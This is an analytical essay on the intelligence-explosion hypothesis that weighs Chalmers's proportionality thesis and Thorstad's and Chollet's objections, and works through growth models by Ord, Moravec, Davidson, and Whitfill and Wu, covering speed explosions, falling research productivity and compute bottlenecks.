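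Epoch AI says that absolute values on the index are meaningless. It calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150, but warns that other things we care about may not change linearly with the index. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the METR time horizon, so steady gains on the index go with exponential growth in the time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with no sign of the yearly decline that El Louadi saw in MMLU.

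The formula shows why growth looks so different on these scales. It makes capability proportional to the logarithm of the odds of success, so it is closely related to Elo. If we measured capability by the odds themselves, linear progress would become exponential, as it does in chess.

Researchers can agree on the order of AI systems much more easily than on the distances between them. *Messier* (2026), a collection of results from tests of AI agents, produces a ranking of 74 models that has a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch's. The comparison uses ranks because the two scales' absolute values aren't comparable. *Frontier Lag* also relies on rank, matching percentiles to convert a 12-point gap on Epoch's index into gaps of 94.7 points on an Elo scale and 5.0 points on a third index. Two of its main findings keep the same direction on all three scales.

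### What could fix the scale

Chalmers relies on intuition, which helps in some cases. It is enough to reject the Abel scale in the example above, on which one machine scores a hundred times as much as another although no test could separate it from the ceiling. It may also be enough to judge that the gap between a mouse and a human is larger than the gap between two humans. But it is far too coarse to distinguish the 9.5% and 9.8% gains in design capacity that led to such different outcomes in the earlier model. Even experts' intuitions about familiar systems are vague. Ho and colleagues suggest thinking in terms of jumps like the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but they have no clear answer when they ask what a system two such jumps ahead could do.

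The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a different objection in the 2012 symposium, that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in intelligence by that measure would still be enormously important. He added that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure.

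The first part of this reply defends the importance of the conclusion, but the argument works only if its premise is also true on the same measure. A human-centred measure could capture what we value in conversation, judgement and general knowledge but have little to do with the ability to design AI. The second part is correct but weak, since some measure can nearly always make the argument work. IQ raises a further difficulty because it scores people by their rank among other people. An IQ of 110 therefore doesn't mean 10% more intelligence than 100, and the scale has little meaning beyond the most intelligent humans.

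Counting the tasks a system can do seems more objective, and the count has a natural zero. But the ratio between two systems' scores depends on which tasks are on the list. If one system solves 10 tasks and another solves 20, the second looks twice as good. Add 80 easy tasks that both can solve, and the scores become 90 and 100, a lead of 11%. A finite list also has a maximum score, so the thesis must eventually fail on it. A score that starts at 50% can grow by a tenth of its current value for only seven generations before the next increase would take it past 100%. We could keep adding harder tasks, but then the growth rate depends on how quickly we make the list harder.

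Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it, is a better scale from a purely mathematical point of view. It has a natural zero and a physical unit, so "10% more" has a clear meaning, and the models of AI research in the previous section can use it directly. But it measures resources rather than intelligence. Ord doubts that unlimited effective compute would make a system good at every intellectual task. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists. A singularity in effective compute could therefore leave AI worse than humans at some things. Someone who states the thesis in terms of effective compute has a clear premise, but must argue separately that the conclusion is about intelligence.

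In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. Thorstad mentions this definition as one way to make the thesis measurable, but leaves readers free to prefer another. Its advantage is that it could produce meaningful ratios. If one system learns a game from 10 examples and another needs 20 to learn it equally well, the first is twice as efficient at learning that game.

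Chollet's definition would still require us to decide how to weigh different skills against each other, and Ord notes that agreeing on what kind of thing intelligence is would not settle the weights. The ratio can also be infinite for an uninteresting reason, since a system that needs no examples to learn a game would be infinitely efficient at it. We also don't know whether efficient learners are proportionately better at designing efficient learners, so Chollet's definition, unlike the Abel construction, doesn't make the thesis true by design.

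The last candidate is H, the capacity we care about. Suppose we care about medical research and measure it by the number of effective treatments a system can develop in a year. This measure has a natural zero, and we can choose it without knowing anything about how AI systems design each other. We can then ask how many generations it takes to go from one treatment a year to a hundred. The answer is the same whatever scale we use for G, because we now use G only to link one generation to the next.

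This removes most of the arbitrariness, but it makes the argument harder to complete. If G is design ability, the Abel construction can guarantee that it rises by 10% per generation, but it can't do the same for treatments per year. In the example with a ceiling, G goes from 1 to 1.21 and stops. If a system at 1.21 can develop only three treatments a year, no later generation will develop a hundred, even though scores on the Abel scale still rise by 10% each time. A defender who measures the outcome this way needs evidence about how treatments, or whatever else H is, increase from one generation to the next.

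## What reasons are there to believe or doubt the thesis?

Chalmers spends only a few sentences on evidence for the thesis. Given an intuitive measure of intelligence, he finds "some plausibility in proportionality theses". He then claims that, if anything, a 10% increase in abilities related to intelligence would bring all sorts of intellectual breakthroughs, so the next generation would gain significantly more than 10%, which is more than his argument requires. As evidence, he compares an average human with Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped to found computer science. He says the difference in their design ability is relatively small, but the difference between their designs is that between "a computer and nothing of importance".

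If each generation gained more than the last, an explosion would take very few generations. If each percentage gain were one and a half times the one before (10%, 15%, 22.5% and so on), intelligence would pass a hundred times its starting level in 9 generations, whereas steady gains of 10% would take 49. If the gains started at 10% and halved each time, intelligence would never rise by more than about 21% in total. Evidence for the thesis has to help us choose between these cases. Thorstad thinks Chalmers's evidence can't, because the remark about breakthroughs only restates the thesis, which leaves the example of Turing as the only support for it.

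### The Turing example

Thorstad objects that the example covers only one moment in the history of computing. Even if returns were more than proportionate in Turing's day, they may not stay that way through a long series of self-improving machines. Chalmers also chose the most favourable moment, before anyone had used up the easy ideas or run into bottlenecks. Thorstad is willing to grant that the thesis held at some points in the past, but he denies that it will keep holding.

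One comparison can't establish a trend. But the thesis compares designers, not periods, and the same easy ideas were available to Turing and his average contemporary, so the early date doesn't obviously favour the thesis. Once those ideas have gone, the gap between a brilliant designer and an average one might even widen, just as raising the bar in a high jump separates the good jumpers from everyone else. In a line of self-improving machines, however, each machine is more intelligent than its maker and also faces a harder problem. A comparison between contemporaries can't show whether the added intelligence outweighs the added difficulty.

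Thorstad also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. The thesis is that more intelligent systems are better designers, but his example starts with a difference in design ability rather than in intelligence. According to Thorstad, many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less capable of designing intelligent systems. If so, the thesis is false of humans. François Chollet similarly observed in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that millions of people have IQs above 150 but few of them accomplish anything notable.

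A defender could reply that design capacity means what people could build if they tried, and most of Turing's brilliant contemporaries never tried to build a computer. John von Neumann did, and was very good at it. Thorstad names nobody who tried and failed. But the average person never tried either, so "nothing of importance" would no longer be evidence that the average person has low capacity. The defender could instead restrict the thesis to some class of AI systems, as Chalmers allows, but then Turing and his contemporaries would not be evidence for or against it.

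The example also gives Turing too much credit. Konrad Zuse built a working programmable computer in Berlin in 1941, and a team in Philadelphia completed another, ENIAC, in 1945. Without Turing, the world would still have had computers, perhaps later or in a different form. So one exceptional designer contributed much less than the whole difference between having computers and having none.

### Replacing intelligence with design ability

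Chalmers's argument works with any capacity that amplifies itself, so he could avoid the slide by talking about design ability throughout. The example would then have to show that a small difference in design ability between two people led to a large difference in the design ability of the systems they designed.

Thorstad argues that this version fails for two reasons. First, Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything. Second, it is unclear why we should call the difference between Turing and an average person small, since Turing's work is good evidence that his design ability was far above average. If we judge designers by what they design, any gap between the designs becomes an equal gap between the designers, and the example is proportionate by construction. To avoid this, we need another way to measure the designers. The obvious candidate is intelligence, which brings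 back the original problem.

Chalmers may have had in mind a scale from mice to superintelligence, on which all humans are close together. But on that scale, an early computer was far less intelligent than the people who built it. The example therefore comes from a range where the takeoff condition fails, while the thesis matters most for designers who can build something more intelligent than themselves. Comparing a computer with nothing is also a poor way to measure a ratio, because almost anything is an enormous multiple of a number close to zero.

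In his 2012 reply, Chalmers repeated that small differences in design capacity tend to produce much greater differences in the systems designed, and noted that McDermott hadn't addressed this. He gave no new example, but better ones are now available because AI systems that write code and run experiments have some design ability, which Turing's computers lacked.

### What human evolution can measure

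Yudkowsky uses a longer series than Chalmers. His case for an explosion starts from the evolution of the human brain. He says evolution did not need exponentially more optimization for each substantial gain in cognitive performance. For example, getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

In round numbers, *Australopithecus* appeared 4 million years ago with a brain of 450 cubic centimetres, *Homo erectus* 2 million years ago with 900, and *Homo sapiens* 300,000 years ago with 1,350. Each step added about the same amount of brain, and the second took slightly less time than the first. If the second step had been ten times as hard as the first, it would have taken 20 million years. Yudkowsky calls his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but says a slightly fuller analysis reaches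 roughly the same conclusion.

These figures are evidence of how hard it is to improve a brain when the process improving it stays the same. Natural selection did not become more intelligent as brains grew. The thesis is about how much more a better designer can achieve, and no early human designed a mind, so we can't get any values of G′ from the fossils. Yudkowsky connects the figures to the thesis by supposing that an AI's own ability takes the place of natural selection's steady effort. For this to produce an explosion, a more intelligent AI must supply correspondingly more design effort, which is a large part of what the thesis claims.

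The evidence is at best a rough measure of difficulty. Equal periods imply equal effort only if selection for intelligence was equally strong in both, and it may have strengthened as people competed more with one another. Brain size is also a doubtful measure of intelligence. If we used it anyway, the two gains would be equal in cubic centimetres but would fall from 100% to 50% in percentage terms.

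Achievements are no easier to interpret. People 100,000 years ago had much the same brains as ours, but no farming, writing or metal tools. Most of the visible gap in achievement between us and *Homo erectus* therefore comes from culture. According to Chalmers, the economist Robin Hanson thinks the intelligence of human communities has risen over the past 100,000 years by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human. If that is even roughly right, the kind of intelligence that matters for achievement can rise enormously while brains barely change.

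Yudkowsky draws a more careful conclusion from brain size. Our brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and natural selection favours a larger brain only while the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs the energy it needs. Millions of years of growth therefore suggest that the benefit of extra tissue was increasing, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. If AI is similar, better software would make extra hardware more valuable, and the two would reinforce each other. But the benefit here is reproductive success, which could have risen without any change in how much intelligence a larger brain brings. Being slightly cleverer than the neighbours might have become more useful as groups grew larger. Cooking and meat might also have made large brains easier to feed, so brains could have grown even if the benefit of extra tissue hadn't risen.

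Our evidence also comes from a planet where intelligence did evolve. In their contribution to the 2012 symposium, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this could have taken extraordinary luck, since observers would find themselves on such a planet however rare it was. That luck could hide rising difficulty. Suppose that evolution has to complete two steps, the second normally takes ten times as long as the first, and both normally take far longer than a planet remains habitable. Hanson showed in 1998 that on the few planets where both happen in time, they take about equally long on average. Observers on those planets should therefore expect to find roughly equal intervals, even though the second step was ten times as hard.

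But on those planets, the steps could happen at almost any time in the planet's history. A step that could happen at any time in 4 billion years has only about a one in a thousand chance of happening in a particular 4 million. Several large gains in human brain size happened within about 4 million years, so they were probably not lucky steps of this kind. So the fossils are still decent evidence that brains didn't become drastically harder to improve over this range.

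Yudkowsky also cites human history as a reason to expect an AI's growth curve to lie sharply above ours. Farming, science and computers have all brought gains that people used to make further gains, although nobody could use them to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level circuitry. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself. He also describes an opposing view, which he attributes roughly to Hanson. The world has long been full of intelligent agents who use their discoveries to make more, and the result has been roughly exponential growth. On this view, running intelligence on silicon instead of carbon gives us no reason to expect anything different.

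Yudkowsky seems right that growth would be faster if designers could improve their own minds, because this would add a feedback loop that humans have lacked. How much faster depends on the loop's strength. Under Cunningham and colleagues' rule, growth accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1. If the existing loops add up to 0.6, a new one of strength 0.5 is enough to make growth accelerate, but one of strength 0.05 makes little difference. We can't tell which strength is closer to the truth from a period when the loop didn't exist.

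### When proportionality fails

People can improve the minds of those who come after them by teaching them. Yet centuries of teachers training teachers have not produced a "teaching explosion," so the idea is an objection to Good's argument as well as a joke about it.

Chalmers thinks proportionality arguably fails even for ordinary teachers. It could easily fail there because a teacher is only one influence on a pupil, alongside talent, effort and experience. Suppose a pupil's eventual skill rises with the fifth root of the teacher's. A teacher who is 10% better than average then produces pupils who are about 1.9% better than average. When those pupils become teachers, their pupils are only 0.4% better, and the next group 0.08%. The advantage soon becomes negligible, even though nobody is near the limit of what a brain can do.

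In this example, proportionality fails because the teacher contributes only a small part of the result and because each new pupil starts again from ordinary talent. AI developers don't have to start again, since they can copy a program exactly and build on it. But their contribution is more like the teacher's than it may seem, because a language model acquires its skills from enormous amounts of data and computing power rather than from developers writing them in line by line. A designer who is 10% more intelligent doesn't automatically have 10% more data or computing power.

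A defender can reply that more intelligent designers will find ways to manage with less data and computing power, as AI researchers have repeatedly done. This is a good reply if such improvements keep coming, but Thorstad expects that they won't.

### Do harder ideas mean slower progress?

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that nobody restocks. The first fish caught are in shallow water and easy to fool, but later ones are deeper and harder to fool, and the time between catches grows from minutes to hours, days or weeks. He says many social scientists think nearly all research is like this beyond some point. A fixed amount of work then produces less and less, which economists call falling research productivity.

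He gives three examples:

- **Medicine.** In the 1950s, each billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- **Farming.** Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased agricultural research spending by over 60%, but growth in crop yields dropped by 15%.
- **Computer chips.** Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law only because companies put far more labour and capital into research.

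Chips are the most relevant example because AI runs on them. Over the 43 years in which research productivity fell 18-fold, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. If the fall was even, each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before. Whether progress would slow down if AI did the research depends on how much each doubling adds to research capacity. The table assumes that the first doubling takes two years and that the research effort needed rises by 14.4% with each doubling.

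| Extra research capacity from each doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.7 years | 39 years |
| 10% | 2.8 years | 24 years |
| 14.4% | 2 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 2 months | 7.9 years |
| 100% | 5 days | 4.7 years |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in every row. The time an improvement takes is the effort it needs divided by the effort available per year, so progress slows only if the effort needed grows faster than the effort available. A sceptic who expects harder ideas to slow progress therefore has to assume this as well. In the Jones model, the effort available grows faster than the effort needed when λ/β is above 1.

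Thorstad's examples from medicine and farming are good evidence that ideas get harder to find. But new drugs and wheat varieties don't do research, so these examples don't show what happens when research produces better researchers, whose greater ability could keep up with the growing difficulty.

The chip industry did have some feedback, since engineers used computers to design chips. Productivity fell 18-fold despite that help, which suggests that better computers alone were not enough to sustain Moore's law. This supports Thorstad, although computers that help engineers with calculations are very different from AI that can replace the engineers. Doubling the number of transistors also doesn't automatically double the amount of research, and building a chip factory takes time however good the design is. The last row of the table is a condition for runaway growth rather than a forecast.

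Thorstad accepts that human research productivity falls partly because large bodies of knowledge are hard to master, and that AI researchers would be good at mastering them. But he regards the depletion of easy discoveries as "a feature of problems, not agents". Any sensible researcher starts with the easiest discoveries, so later ones will be harder for an AI too.

Thorstad is surely right that an AI can also run out of easy discoveries, but which discoveries are easy depends on the researcher. A trawler with sonar could find plenty of fish where people with rods had given up. It would eventually deplete that water too, and its owners would need better equipment to continue. The thesis implies that each generation of AI will be capable enough to keep making discoveries as they get harder. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that falling research productivity concerns what a fixed amount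 of research achieves, not how much research AI could supply. His argument that ideas get harder to find therefore doesn't settle whether AI could supply enough research to make up for the decline.

A system's design capacity is the best system it can build given how hard the problem is. If the thesis is true for some range of systems, their abilities rise fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty over that range, so falling productivity is not an additional obstacle.

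### Chollet's argument from science

Chollet's 2017 essay uses science as an example, which is a harder case for believers in the thesis. Science does have feedback, since it produces computers, instruments and methods that scientists use to do more science. Chollet wrote that the number of researchers doubles every 15 to 20 years and that their computers improve exponentially, but he judged scientific progress to be only linear. Physics, for instance, arguably advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.

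Chollet attributed this partly to easy discoveries running out. He also thought that researchers find it harder to cooperate in a large field, and that they have to train for longer and specialise more narrowly as knowledge grows. He expected similar obstacles to hold back self-improving AI.

Yudkowsky replied later that year. He broadly accepted the description of recent science but tended to blame human bureaucracies, and he didn't expect a single unified AI to have the same trouble. Human brains also don't grow as knowledge accumulates, and every new person has to learn from scratch what a machine could copy.

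The point about copying is strong because software can avoid a burden that people can't. Blaming bureaucracy is less convincing, because research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold even though chip companies compete fiercely and have strong reasons to cut wasteful procedures. We also can't assume that advanced AI will work as a single agent. A large group of AIs doing research might have coordination problems, much as Good thought that brains with too many neurons might. Yudkowsky's reply is weakest on Chollet's point about easy discoveries, and he allowed that physics may be running out of them.

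Still, Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises alone, because it also depends on how much each discovery adds to research capacity. Much of the growth in scientific effort came from societies paying for more researchers, which isn't the kind of return on earlier discoveries that matters here. The growth due to better computers is closer to that kind of return, but we don't know how large it was. The claim that progress was linear also depends on how we rate the importance of different discoveries, and people could reasonably use different scales.

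Chollet's argument does show that some feedback isn't enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Scientists have used their discoveries to improve their tools for centuries without causing one. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why its feedback will be much stronger, and the best explanation is that AI research could improve the researchers themselves.

### The weak and strong singularity hypotheses

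Thorstad says that predicting sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim and so requires extraordinary evidence. One response is to claim less. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson separate a weak singularity hypothesis from a strong one and find the weak one much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly and quickly produce changes that matter for safety.

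Thorstad dislikes this move. In an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he said that people, whom he didn't name, had been promoting a weak hypothesis on which growth need not accelerate and AI need not become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the leading humans. He called this an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion, and accused its supporters of using the word "weak" to back away from what people had said. He said that until recently everyone agreed that the hypothesis involved accelerating growth.

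His history is only partly right. In 2010 Chalmers used "singularity" mainly to mean an intelligence explosion through Good's mechanism, whether or not speed or intelligence goes to infinity. Steady gains of 10% per generation would satisfy that definition. But Chalmers also expected AI to surpass us by as much as we surpass mice, so a hypothesis about more modest gains is a retreat from his. The weak hypothesis could still be true even if its supporters used to believe something stronger.

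Under the earlier rule G′ = c × G^q, the thesis is true when q is at least 1. The table shows how much of the thesis a more modest target requires. It gives the value that q must exceed for intelligence to rise by a given factor from a starting level of 1.

| Target | If the first gain is 10% | If the first gain is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the starting level | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| 10 times | 0.96 | 0.82 |
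| 100 times | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 times | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Intelligence can double after a first gain of 50% even if a 10% increase in a designer's intelligence brings only about 4% more design capacity. So the weak hypothesis can be true even if the thesis is badly wrong. Whether a doubling would be worrying depends on the scale, but people could have good reason to worry about AI far below a hundred times the human level.

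The strength of the feedback matters less for modest targets, even if each generation builds on the last, so that intelligence has no ceiling. In the equation for growth over time, with k = 1, intelligence doubles in 1 unit of time if better AI doesn't speed up research at all (p = 0), and in 0.5 units if growth is heading for a singularity (p = 2). A hundredfold rise takes 99 units in the first case and 0.99 in the second. The stronger feedback cuts the time by a factor of 2 for the small target and 100 for the large one. Someone who defends only the weak hypothesis can therefore give up much of the thesis, but has to show that progress will already be fast when AI takes over the research.

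## Could faster AI researchers cause an explosion without being smarter?

AI research could also accelerate because AI researchers run on ever faster computers, even if no machine is more intelligent than the last. Yudkowsky described this idea in a 1996 web essay, *Staring at the Singularity*, which Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two subjective years of work, where a subjective year is a year's worth of thinking, and that human-level AI systems take over the work, running on the computers they are improving. The first doubling takes them two calendar years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on.

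| Doubling | How long it takes | Time since the start | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2 | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3 | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 3.996 years | 1,024 |
| 21 | 1 minute | 4 years less a minute | 2.1 million |

The times add up to four years, so speed passes every finite level before the four years are over. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. It doesn't need the proportionality thesis, because intelligence stays the same throughout. It needs only the matching claim about speed, that a researcher who runs twice as fast does the same thinking in half the time, and this is true by definition. But the argument also makes three assumptions that are not:

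- Each doubling takes the same amount of thinking.
- Nothing except thinking takes time.
- Computers can keep getting faster without limit.

The argument can still hold if each doubling is somewhat harder than the last. If each needs 50% more thinking than the one before, the doublings take 2 years, 1.5 years, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of 8 years. The speed explosion fails only if the thinking needed at least doubles each time. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell at a rate that works out to about 14% more effort per doubling, far less than the 100% increase that would prevent the explosion.

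The other two assumptions are much less plausible. At the 21st doubling, the AI systems would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of computers in one minute. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out endless doublings, though he thinks speed could still far exceed the human level. Yudkowsky's essay, which predicted a singularity by 2021, is now labelled "obsolete", and he doesn't endorse its argument from hardware trends in his later work.

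Chalmers traces the speed explosion to a paper by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff 1985) describes AI researchers that become cheaper and more numerous rather than faster. Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years when only human computer scientists work on it, and that a larger research community brings the cost down proportionately faster. A fixed annual budget then buys more artificial scientists every year, and they reduce the cost faster still. If one year's budget initially buys a tenth of the human community's research capacity, the equations give an infinite number of researchers after about 11 years. Solomonoff took this as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that point. He still thought that growth of at least a hundredfold was very likely if new technologies kept replacing old ones.

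### How quickly speed has to rise

A singularity requires far less than a doubling of speed in every generation. The roboticist Hans Moravec looked for the minimum in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed, as independent inventions can. For example, an algorithm that halves the work and a chip with twice the circuits might together make a computer four times as fast. He then decided this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. But his equations still produced a singularity when speed rose only as the square of knowledge. When speed rose in direct proportion to knowledge, growth was only exponential.

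We can see the same difference by counting generations. Suppose every generation takes two subjective years of thinking, and the nth generation runs n times as fast as the first. The generations take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. Their sum grows without limit, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, so there is no singularity, although 20 years is enough for about 12,000 generations. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the times are 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and infinitely many generations fit into 3.3 years.

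Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that the dividing line for a singularity is only just above direct proportion. Speeds that rise with the number of generations, n, as n × log n are slightly too slow, while n × (log n)² is fast enough.

### One explosion without the other

Chalmers says that the two explosions are logically independent, but he also describes a case that combines them. Suppose that within two subjective years, each machine can produce another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level.

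Here speed shortens the generation times, but intelligence grows without limit only because every gain is 10%. The table combines two patterns of generation time with two patterns of gain, starting from an intelligence of 1.

| | Gains of 10% every time | Gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5%… |
|---|---|---|
| Every generation takes 2 years | Passes 100 after 98 years and keeps rising | Approaches 1.21 |
| Generations take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months… | Passes every finite level within 4 years | Approaches 1.21 within 4 years |

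In the bottom right-hand case, the machines go through infinitely many generations in four years and end up only about 21% more intelligent than the first. Greater speed lets them approach the limit on their intelligence sooner without raising it.

The combined argument doesn't depend much on unlimited speed. Suppose the machines stop getting faster after 20 doublings, at about a million times the starting speed. Each later generation then takes a minute. A hundredfold rise in intelligence takes 49 generations, so the last 29 take 29 minutes. Even with a limit of 1,024 times the starting speed, each generation after the tenth takes about 17 hours, and the hundredfold rise is complete about a month after the end of year four. The argument depends much more on the steady 10% gains in intelligence, which the proportionality thesis is meant to justify.

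### Ord's theorem on generation time

The growth equation, in which the rate of improvement is k × A^p, assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. Real improvements arrive in steps, because a better AI system can't help until it is finished. If k is 1, p is 2 and A starts at 1, the equation has A reaching infinity at time 1. If improvements take effect only once per unit of time, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite at every date.

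In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out what a singularity requires when progress comes in steps of varying length. It occurs exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times have a finite sum. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.
- The gains, measured in points, have an infinite sum. This is the boundlessness condition.

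If the times have an infinite sum, only finitely many generations are complete by any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't add up to infinity. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling no matter how many generations there are. If the times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite sum, infinitely many generations finish by some date and carry A past every level.

Meeting one condition, however easily, doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's two extreme examples, the nth generation takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, it takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. The gains are vastly larger in the first example, but only the second has a singularity, because its generation times shrink slightly faster.

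However, the first example is far more explosive in practice. If A starts at 1 and the unit of time is a month, both processes complete four generations in just over two months. By then, A has 620 digits in the first example and is about 3.1 in the second. The second process takes more than eight years to reach its singularity. So we can use Ord's theorem to determine whether growth becomes infinite, but not to judge how soon AI will reach any particular level.

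The theorem also separates generation time from doubling time, which is how long A takes to double. If every generation takes a month but the gains keep growing, the doubling time can shrink towards zero without a singularity. Ord suggests governments could require leading AI developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for training on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

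### An explosion that ends in steps

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a floor while each generation still improves AI by a constant factor, he expects an explosion to have four phases:

1. Humans do all the research, and AI improves exponentially at a moderate rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so the growth rate itself rises.
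3. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
4. AI approaches a ceiling and its growth levels off.

Suppose each generation brings a 10% gain and the first takes a year. Each later generation takes 10% less time than the one before, until the time per generation reaches the floor.

| Shortest possible generation | Time for a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|
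| No floor | 9.9 years |
| 1 month | 11.3 years |
| 6 months | 26 years |
| 1 year, so no speed-up | 49 years |

Without a floor, this process has a singularity at ten years. A one-month floor removes the singularity but delays the hundredfold rise by less than a year and a half. Once generations take a month, AI more than triples every year, compared with growth of 10% in the first year. A six-month floor delays the hundredfold rise by over 16 years. The length of the shortest generation therefore matters much more than whether a floor exists.

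Ord also warns that AI research could become dangerously fast without any change in the shape of growth. If AI made research ten times as fast, society would have one year to adapt to a decade's worth of progress.

### What faster researchers still wait for

Suppose a project takes ten months, of which researchers spend nine thinking and one waiting for a training run. Even if they thought infinitely fast, the project would still take a month. Speeding up nine-tenths of a process therefore makes the whole at most ten times as fast, a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Most of the gain comes from the first tenfold increase in thinking speed, which makes the project 5.3 times as fast. A hundredfold increase makes it 9.2 times as fast.

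Applying this to Yudkowsky's series removes the singularity. If a tenth of the first two years, or 2.4 months, is waiting time that never shrinks, twenty doublings take 7.6 years instead of four. After that, speed doubles about every 2.4 months, so it rises 32-fold a year for as long as the technology allows. Progress can therefore still be extremely fast when the waiting time is small, but if it makes up half of the first two years, twenty doublings take 22 years.

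The same rule helps explain why better computers haven't already caused a speed explosion in chip design. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky considers the objection that Moore's law is already self-reinforcing because chip engineers use computers. He asks how much faster chips would improve if Intel's engineers had computers from 2018, then still in the future, sealed so that the engineers couldn't study their design. If an engineer spends a tenth of the day waiting for calculations, even infinitely fast computers save only that tenth. Once the engineers are programs, faster computers speed up the other nine-tenths too.

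Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit on algorithms. If building an AI model takes two processes and AI can make only one of them cheaper, progress comes in a "growth spurt" that ends when the other process accounts for nearly all the cost. A process can also run out of room to improve. For example, if software already uses a chip at 50% efficiency, no amount of thinking can more than double that.

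Chip production involves the longest waits, because manufacturers have to build factories and sometimes invent new production methods, which can take decades. AI researchers could avoid these waits by improving only software, but they would still have to wait for training runs and experiments to finish.

Training the largest models from scratch takes months. In the Forethought research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson concludes that retraining would slow an explosion but wouldn't stop progress from accelerating. If a new method makes training twice as efficient, developers can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. They can use part of each gain to shorten the next training run.

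In Davidson's simulations, a software explosion takes about three times as long with retraining as without it if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days. Except with very extreme assumptions, the explosion lasts more than ten months with a 100-day first run and more than seven months with a 30-day one. Forethought published the note as rough work in which it had less confidence. The reasoning is plausible as long as training runs can keep getting shorter. They presumably can't do so forever, and Ord expects them to reach a minimum length that ends any singular growth.

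### Is experimental computing power a bottleneck?

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If they think a thousand times as fast but can run no more experiments than before, they may spend most of their time waiting for results. But they could use the extra thinking to choose experiments more carefully or to learn more from small ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, try to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, a fixed amount of computing power limits research however much thinking the researchers do. With σ below 1, an explosion could happen only if discoveries got so much easier as software improved that even a fixed team of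 humans could eventually cause one, which they find fairly implausible.

Amdahl's law is a special case of their formula, with σ = 0.5. If thinking and computing power start with equal weight, a hundredfold increase in thinking alone then multiplies research effort by just under 2. With σ = 2.58, the same increase multiplies research effort by about 35, and with σ = 0 it has no effect.

The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek at various times between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by using much more computing power per employee, this suggests that one can replace the other. In one analysis, Whitfill and Wu measure computing power directly. In the other, they count how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, since these experiments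 need more computing power as the models grow. The table gives their estimates of σ.

| Data | Counting computing power | Counting large experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method of pricing computing power | 0.89 | −0.13 |

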